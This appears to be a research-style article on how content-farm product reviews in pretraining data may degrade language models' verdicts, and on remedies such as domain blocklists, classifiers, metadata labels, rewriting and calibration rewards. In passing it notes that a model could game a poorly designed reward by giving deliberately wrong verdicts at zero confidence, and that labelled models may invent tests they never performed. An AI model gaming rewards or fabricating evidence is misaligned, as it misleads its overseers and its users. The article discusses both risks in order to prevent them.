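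More test products can't compensate for too few training runs. Two models trained on the same corpus will differ if their random starting values or the order of their training text differ. If this variation gives accuracy a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about 4.2 points, almost as large as the effect the team is looking for. Five runs per corpus reduce the margin to about 2.2 points. The 1.5 is a guess, which the team could replace with an estimate from a few runs on one corpus.

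A model also has to be large enough to do the task. If it guesses on every product, all three corpora will look equally good. The source effect that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found became noticeable only at about a billion parameters, while the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted faded more during instruction tuning in larger models. Testing two sizes, such as one billion and seven billion parameters, would show whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size, but applying that trend to today's largest models would still be a guess.

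Training a model takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token. For one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, that is 6 × 10²⁰ calculations, or about 420 hours on a processor that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. Five pretraining runs on each of three corpora at the smaller model size, plus three on each at the larger size, would take about 32,500 processor-hours, or about three weeks on 64 processors. A large laboratory could easily afford this, and so could some universities.

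Imperfect labels will make the effect look smaller. In the earlier example, where content farms wrote 60% of the reviews, removing them all would raise discrimination from 26 points to 65. Suppose instead that a classifier removes 70% of the farm reviews and, by mistake, 10% of the honest ones. The honest share of the remaining reviews is then

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18) = 67%

and the discrimination is 43 points. The gain is 17 points instead of 39. If the classifier removed 70% of both kinds, there would be no gain at all, and the team might wrongly conclude that farm reviews are harmless. People should therefore label a sample from each finished corpus before training starts, to check that the corpora differ as intended.

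### Cheaper evidence from open models

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. A team can run the swap test on each checkpoint of an open model such as OLMo to see when its verdicts begin to depend on the evidence. If praise becomes more likely for good and bad products alike while discrimination stays flat, the model is probably learning the tone of reviews without the judgment. But each later checkpoint has also been trained on more of everything else, so the test can't isolate the effect of content farms. A sudden change in the data mixture would be more informative, although developers often change other settings at the same time, such as how strongly each text alters the model.

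If a model's discrimination is already poor in its base version, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, then post-training can't be the original cause. Testing the base version is probably the best place to start, because it requires no training and can use the same test products as a later experiment.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of OLMo models for passages that match an answer word for word. It could show that a sentence of praise appears on hundreds of affiliate pages. That would be good evidence about where the model could have found the wording, but honest reviewers use many of the same phrases, and a match doesn't prove that the page influenced the answer. The tool would also miss a verdict that the model learned from content farms but expressed in new words.

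Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a text had more or less weight in training. They can link a text to an output even when the two share no wording. A team could therefore add up the estimated influence of labelled content-farm pages on the probability that the model praises a known bad product, and compare the total with that for reviews based on real testing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider these methods less mature than measures of calibration. In the study by Xia and colleagues, influence estimates gave opposite results for two sizes of the same model. The estimates are also least reliable for large changes, such as removing every content farm. Before trusting them, a team should remove the few thousand pages with the highest estimated influence, retrain a small model and check whether its praise for bad products falls by about the predicted amount.

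## What a data team can do about it

If these tests trace weak judgments to the pretraining corpus, the obvious remedy is to remove the templated pseudo-analysis. A team can also label the pages, rewrite them or replace web text altogether, and it can try to correct the model later, in post-training. Studies of these methods mostly measured benchmark scores or how well a model predicts text, so the methods' effect on judgments has to be partly inferred.

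### Blocking whole sites

The easiest way to remove templated pseudo-analysis is to exclude a list of domains. Annotators can compile the list by judging several pages from each site together. Applying it to a crawl takes almost no computation, because the program only has to read each page's web address.

A fairly short list of domains can cover a lot of text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig et al., 2025) reports that the most frequent 2% of domains in DCLM supply 65% of the data. Quality scores won't necessarily expose bad domains. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2025) lists the domains with the most pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers rated highly in a 2021 snapshot. At least two student-essay sites are in the top 1,000 for both classifiers, and a domain whose name advertises wholesale outlet shoes is in the top 1,000 for the FineWeb-Edu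 classifier.

The blog host WordPress comes first on both lists. Blocking all of it would remove thousands of honest bloggers along with any content farms, so the blocklist has to name individual blogs. If a magazine tests only some kinds of product, the blocklist has to name the sections that cover the others. Obscure sites are also the last to be added, and AI text is most common on them. Owners can move a blocked farm to a new domain in an afternoon, so the team has to update the blocklist for every crawl.

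### Filtering on several properties at once

A team can use the propella-1 labels to filter pages by a combination of properties, such as low commercial bias and a high level of reasoning. How the team combines them can greatly change how much of the corpus is removed. Suppose 20% of pages have strong commercial bias, 60% contain little reasoning, and 15% have both faults. Keeping only pages with low bias and plenty of reasoning would remove 20% + 60% − 15% = 65% of the corpus, including the mechanic's two-sentence warning about a bearing. Removing only pages with both faults would take out 15% and keep the mechanic's warning.

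The largest model from Idahl and colleagues takes 10.3 processor-hours to label a million documents, so labelling a billion would take about 10,300 processor-hours and cost roughly $31,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Labelling only the tenth of the crawl that looks evaluative would reduce the cost to about $3,100. Idahl and colleagues have not yet tested whether filtering on these labels improves a trained model. None of the labels covers evidence of testing, so a fluent stock page could pass both versions of the filter.

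### A classifier for evidence of testing

A team that wants to filter on evidence of testing can train a classifier on pages that people have labelled with the rubric. Training takes little computing, and Idahl and colleagues trained each of their models in a few hours on four processors. Labelling takes more work because people have to do it. Language models' labels for "slop" agreed with people's no better than chance. Including pairs of real and edited reviews, like those in the filter audit, helps the classifier learn to recognise evidence of testing rather than particular topics.

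Even a good classifier removes many pages by mistake when its target is rare. Suppose it removes 90% of pseudo-analysis pages and 5% of other pages. If 100 of 1,000 pages are pseudo-analysis, it removes 90 of those and 45 of the other 900, so a third of the pages it removes are mistakes.

| Share of pseudo-analysis before filtering | Removed correctly, per 1,000 pages | Removed by mistake | Innocent share of removed pages |
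| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 27 | 49 | 64% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 11% |

The first row is close to a whole crawl, where most removals would be mistakes. The last row is closer to a set of pages that a team has already picked out as evaluative. Running the classifier only on those pages takes less compute and is far more precise.

The pages a filter removes by mistake won't be a random selection. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose pages earlier filters removed. They collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. The rules from DeepMind's Gopher model removed 40% of pages from online shops and 47% from sites about women's fashion, compared with 19% from legal sites. Many of the shop pages were lists of product names and specifications.

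One quality classifier gave higher scores to text that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit. When it discarded the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, it discarded 33% of those by home inspectors. Many of those pages were probably advertisements, but the classifier could not tell which. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations were also slightly more likely to be removed. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because the East Asian pages often mix languages or contain names that the filter misclassified as foreign text.

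None of these filters checked for evidence of testing. But a classifier trained on polished magazine reviews could easily develop similar biases and remove small businesses' pages, reviews by people writing in a second language, and experts' plain lists of readings. Before deleting anything, the team should measure how many honest reviews from each group the classifier flags.

### The case for removing nothing

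Filtering may matter less as models grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) conclude in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They took random samples of Common Crawl containing 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often making many passes over the same text. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the tokens, and DCLM's full pipeline kept 2%.

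The smallest model did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered text. The main measure was how well they predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written texts. Three simple benchmarks followed roughly the same trend with more noise. When the researchers added pages with their words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model improved at every dose except the largest.

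They estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token crawl would overtake training on a rule-filtered version at about 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. The estimate extrapolates from samples 24,000 times smaller than the crawl. Other evidence on looser filtering is mixed. In one set of experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best cut-off moved from the top 3% of pages toward the top 10% as computing increased. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that aggressive filtering can make a model worse on many tasks.

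Mohri and colleagues did not test judgment or calibration, and their explanation for the result gives a reason to treat reviews differently. A large model can learn that a page of shuffled words is a different kind of text from an article, so the shuffled page does little harm. Wrong answers can do more harm when they appear in the same form as right ones. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen is likely to learn that. The researchers used a language model to look for such contradictions in pages related to exam questions in four subjects, and found that pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages refuting it by more than ten to one. For a bad vacuum cleaner, favorable reviews may well outnumber critical ones by a similar ratio.

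The researchers also derive a formula for when a filter helps. Let P be the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, R the fraction of that text the filter keeps, and W the fraction of wrong-answer text it keeps. The filter reduces the model's error by

−log(P + (1 − P) × W / R)

This is positive only if W is smaller than R, so the filter has to keep a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. In the earlier corpus with two kinds of reviewer, 35% of the reviews of bad products are critical, so P is 0.35. A classifier that removes 70% of farm reviews and 10% of honest ones keeps 37% of the wrong verdicts and 85% of the right ones. This raises the share of critical reviews to 55%.

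Now suppose the filter keeps 14% of farm reviews, which is the FineWeb-Edu classifier's rate for listicles, and 1.6% of honest reviews, which is its rate for user reviews. The share of critical reviews then falls from 35% to 10%. A team with a filter like this would do better to fix it than to add a second one. If no available filter keeps honest reviews at a higher rate than empty ones, it is better to remove nothing.

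### Labelling pages instead of removing them

A label can show the model where a page came from when the text itself may not. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies, marking the useful text undid most of the damage from junk text. Gao and colleagues tried a similar method on real web pages, putting each page's domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training. The model saw the domain but wasn't trained to predict it. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

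A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for normal training. Normal training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels cut the data needed by a third. Gains were similar with other corpora and with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Without the final phase of ordinary pages, the average fell to 50.3%.

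Replacing each site's address with a random code worked just as well as the address itself. Apparently the label only has to show which pages come from the same site, and the model can learn from the text what each site is like. This suits content farms, whose names are often meaningless. Labelling only the most frequent domains worked less well, so the labels should cover obscure sites too.

Addresses can also be used to steer the finished model. In a test of common-sense questions without worked examples, it answered 54.7% correctly with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address in front of the question, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once and did not study how post-training affects these results.

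A team could label pages "tested" or "untested" in the same way. Using the classifier from the previous example, which catches 90% of farm reviews and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, the honest share of reviews labelled "tested" would be

0.38 / (0.38 + 0.06) = 86%

A model that used the label would have a discrimination of 0.86 × 65, or 56 points, compared with 26 for the unlabelled mixture. Deleting the flagged reviews would give the same figure in this example, but labelling keeps a home inspector's page that was wrongly flagged in the corpus, so the model can still learn about houses from it.

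Experiments on other labels suggest that "tested" may be too coarse to speed up training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), full web addresses let a model match 100 billion tokens of normal training after 60 billion, but rounded quality scores and broad topics made no difference. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) got the same speedup from quality scores with a scale at least ten times finer. A coarse score also helped, though less, when it came after the page and the model had to predict it. Adding a fine score to the address gave no lasting benefit. For verdicts, though, training speed is secondary, and the label only has to separate two kinds of review.

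Short questions are a more serious problem for labeling. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments with artificial languages in which labeling the training data helped when the prompt was long enough to reveal the hidden context and hurt when it was too short. "Which cordless vacuum should I buy?" may be too short in this sense, because it doesn't indicate which kind of reviewer should answer.

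The developer could add the "tested" label to every such question. But tested reviews describe tests, so a model asked to continue one may invent a test, with details such as three weeks of use and two cats. The team should therefore check whether the model invents tests, as well as whether its verdicts improve, and use post-training to discourage it from inventing them.

### Rewriting pages

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages that a filter would otherwise discard. Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC, a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are machine-written. For pages with low quality scores, a 12-billion-parameter model paraphrased each passage in the style of Wikipedia. For high-scoring pages, it also wrote questions and answers, condensed versions, and lists of facts.

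In a comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, replacing the low-quality pages with rewritten versions raised the average benchmark score from 52.5% to 54.0%, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. The researchers suspect that rewriting may have introduced some misinformation, and they did not check whether the rewrites were accurate or faithful to the originals.

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to rewrite pages faithfully. They rewarded the models for higher quality scores and for staying close to the original's meaning, structure and length. The rewrites kept about 95% of the original pages' key points. Compared with training on a fixed amount of ordinary text alone, adding the rewrites raised average scores on 22 tasks by 14.5% for the smallest of three models and 3.7% for the largest.

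For an empty review, faithfulness makes matters worse. A faithful rewrite of the untested Halden V6 review might read:

> The Halden V6 is a cordless vacuum cleaner with a 150-watt motor and a runtime of up to 40 minutes. It is among the best models on the market and suits households with children or pets.

The rewrite keeps the unsupported verdict but drops "you can't go wrong" and most of the other signs of where the verdict came from. Yu and Xiong's model often removes advertisements and metadata, which are also clues to a page's origin. Rewritten pages are also more likely to pass a quality filter. Of the rewrites that scored high enough for their final corpus, 63.5% came from pages that had originally scored too low.

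Rewriting can remove useful information from honest reviews too. "We had only one machine and can't tell you how it will age" gives a model evidence of how reliable the rest of the review is, but an encyclopedia-style paraphrase may drop it. The paraphrase may still get a higher quality score than the original, as it did with the tea review.

Nobody seems to have tested how training on rewritten reviews affects a model's verdicts, so the safest course is to label pages before rewriting them and carry the labels over to the new versions. If a reviewer never tested the product, the rewriting prompt could also ask for the specifications alone, without the recommendation, which would turn the page into a product description. Yu and Xiong's reward for preserving meaning would discourage dropping the recommendation, so a team using their method would need an exception for unsupported verdicts.

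### Replacing the web altogether

The most extreme option is to train on a corpus with no web reviews at all. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of nearly 80 billion tokens that language models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a small number of other documents. It includes questions, answers and written-out reasoning, so models trained on it need no separate post-training. On multiple-choice tests, a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher than two models of the same size trained with the same amount of computing, one on Wikipedia text and the other on educational PDFs, even though those two had some post-training to learn the answer format.

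The SYNTH model did worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. This is a severe limitation for reviews, because Wikipedia contains few accounts of how a vacuum cleaner held up after three weeks in a home with two cats. A model trained only on SYNTH may rarely write like a content farm, but it would also know too little to judge most products.

Content farms could still influence SYNTH indirectly. The models that wrote it had trained on other text, probably including web reviews, and could pass on brand preferences, as GPT-4o seemed to do in Parikh's study. Grounding each answer in a Wikipedia passage limits this influence on factual claims, but no such passage can establish whether a product is worth buying.

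### Training a model to state suitable confidence

Post-training is the right place to correct any overconfidence it introduced. One option is to correct the reward model's bias toward high stated confidence, as in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*.

A more direct method is to reward the verdict and its stated confidence together. Suppose the model gives a verdict and a confidence c, and the outcome o is 1 if a laboratory later finds the verdict right and 0 if not. The reward could be

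o − (c − o)²

The second term is the squared difference from the Brier score. If the verdict has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p × (1 − c)² − (1 − p) × c²

The average reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence c equals its true chance p of being right. The model therefore does best by choosing the verdict most likely to be right and stating its true chance. With a 70% chance of being right, it gets 0.49 on average by stating 70% and 0.40 by stating 100%. A reward for accuracy alone would average 0.70 in both cases, so it would not encourage the model to state its confidence honestly.

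The first term matters. Without it, a model could deliberately give a wrong verdict, state 0% confidence and collect the highest possible reward.

This method needs products with known test results, perhaps a few thousand, and a separate set for evaluation. It also can't add knowledge the model lacks. If a model can't tell good vacuums from bad ones and half of them are good, it will learn to give every vacuum a 50% chance of being good, which is accurate but doesn't help a buyer choose. If the base model's probability of praise differs between good and bad products, post-training can teach it a stricter threshold for recommending a product.

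Training examples can also teach a model to hedge. In SYNTH, 20% of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything. The dataset's written reasoning marks steps as certain or uncertain. When the researchers removed this reasoning from the training data, the score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, fell by 9.1 percentage points. That change removed both the logical steps and the confidence marks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either.

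For reviews, the team could train the model on the versions from the swap test, pairing each with a verdict, reason and confidence that fit its evidence. Too many examples without test notes would teach the model to hedge even when the notes are clear, so the team should test the model on every version, using new products.

### Matching the remedy to the finding

| Finding from the audit or tests | What to try first | What to check afterwards |
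| --- | --- | --- |
| A filter keeps empty reviews more often than real ones | Change that filter, or exempt reviews from it | Keep rates for both kinds on new pages |
| A few hundred sites hold most of the pseudo-analysis | Block those sites or sections | New domains with the same owner or template |
| Pseudo-analysis is spread over many sites, and a classifier recognises it well | Remove flagged pages, but only among evaluative ones | Which honest writers lose pages |
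| The classifier also flags many honest reviews | Label pages instead of removing them | Verdicts on short questions, and invented tests |
| The corpus contains very few tested reviews | Add tested reviews, since removal can't create them | Discrimination on products outside the new reviews |
| The pipeline rewrites web pages | Label before rewriting, and drop unsupported verdicts | A hand-checked sample of originals and rewrites |
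| The base model separates good products from bad, but the finished model is overconfident | Correct the reward in post-training | Calibration on products and on trivia |
| The base model separates them weakly, and retraining is too expensive | Post-train on products with known test results | Discrimination as well as calibration |
| Verdicts are sound until the model searches the web | Change which pages the search returns, and leave the corpus alone | Verdicts with fixed sets of real and empty reviews |
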